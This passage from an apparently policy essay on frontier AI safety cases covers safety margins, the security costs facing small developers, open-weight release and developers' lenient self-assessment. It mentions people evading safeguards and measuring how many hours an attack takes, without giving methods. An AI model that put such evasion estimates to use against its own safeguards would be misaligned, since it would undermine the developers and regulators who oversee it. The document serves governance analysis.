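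Another option is to require a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice requires one, to allow for weak testing and for people who get around the safeguards, but that developers often leave it out. Clymer and colleagues offer another partial answer by measuring how many hours an attack takes. Testers can observe this directly, but a few paid testers may not predict what thousands of customers will find.

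### The cost to smaller developers

A strict floor may also favour rich companies. A security programme that costs $50 million a year takes 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million. Cost is a problem even for large developers. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic concluded that meeting some of its earlier commitments on its own would be prohibitively expensive. It now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards, but only if it can do so at a comparable cost.

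The danger from a stolen model does not depend on the size of the company that lost it, so a lower standard for small developers would leave the public to bear the harm from a theft. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer can mainly adjust a model's capabilities. A small developer that cannot afford a tier's safeguards can therefore keep its models below that tier. It might also rent secure computing from a larger company, though it would then depend on a competitor.

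Setting a limit for each threat path is fairer than requiring a fixed list of equipment. A developer with ten employees may be able to control internal access with a few hardware keys, while one with 5,000 may need a large insider programme. If the rule required every developer to run such a programme, the small developer would pay for protection it did not need.

### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights removes the protection of the classifier, vetting and account bans, just as theft does. A licence may still forbid weapons work, but the developer cannot see who breaks it. In the path table, the chance that a would-be customer succeeds rises from 0.0018 to 0.5, because the filtered training data is the only safeguard left and he can retrain the model as easily as a thief could.

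This objection limits which safeguards can count towards the tier, but it does not show that the tier is unworkable. A safeguard that works only while the developer hosts the model should not count once the weights are public. The developer then has to rely on filtering the training data, releasing a weaker model, or evidence that the model was never dangerous enough to reach the tier.

Supporters of open release can also argue that public models help defenders prepare. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their safety case, but they explain how their calculation could include it. Stronger defences would lower either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does, but not the time needed to evade the safeguards. A developer who claims this benefit should estimate it for the particular harm, since faster repair of software flaws, for instance, would do nothing against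 a biological weapon.

### Lenient self-assessment

The most serious objection to safety cases is that a developer with a product to sell will judge its own case generously. Williams and Freund similarly complain that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". Vague standards make generous judgements easier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 50 per cent for how precisely it defined its deployment measures, because the company called its list of safeguards illustrative and did not commit to using them.

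Even an honest safety case can mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* shows that advocates of AI safety cases justify them partly by pointing to their use in other safety-critical fields. That precedent is weaker when the developer both writes and approves the safety case, which the DOE does not let its contractors do.

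A fixed list does not solve the problem if the developer can rewrite it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. The same objection would apply to a list of barriers.

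The remedy is to divide the work among a regulator, the developer and outside testers. The regulator could set the limit for each threat path, the developer could choose its safeguards and write the safety case, and the testers could try to defeat both the safeguards and the safety case. Aviation already separates the first task from the others. The US regulator, not the aircraft makers, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours.

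Anthropic argues that broad outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up. Reviewers would also need some protection from the companies they review, since a developer that can replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one is still, in effect, assessing itself.
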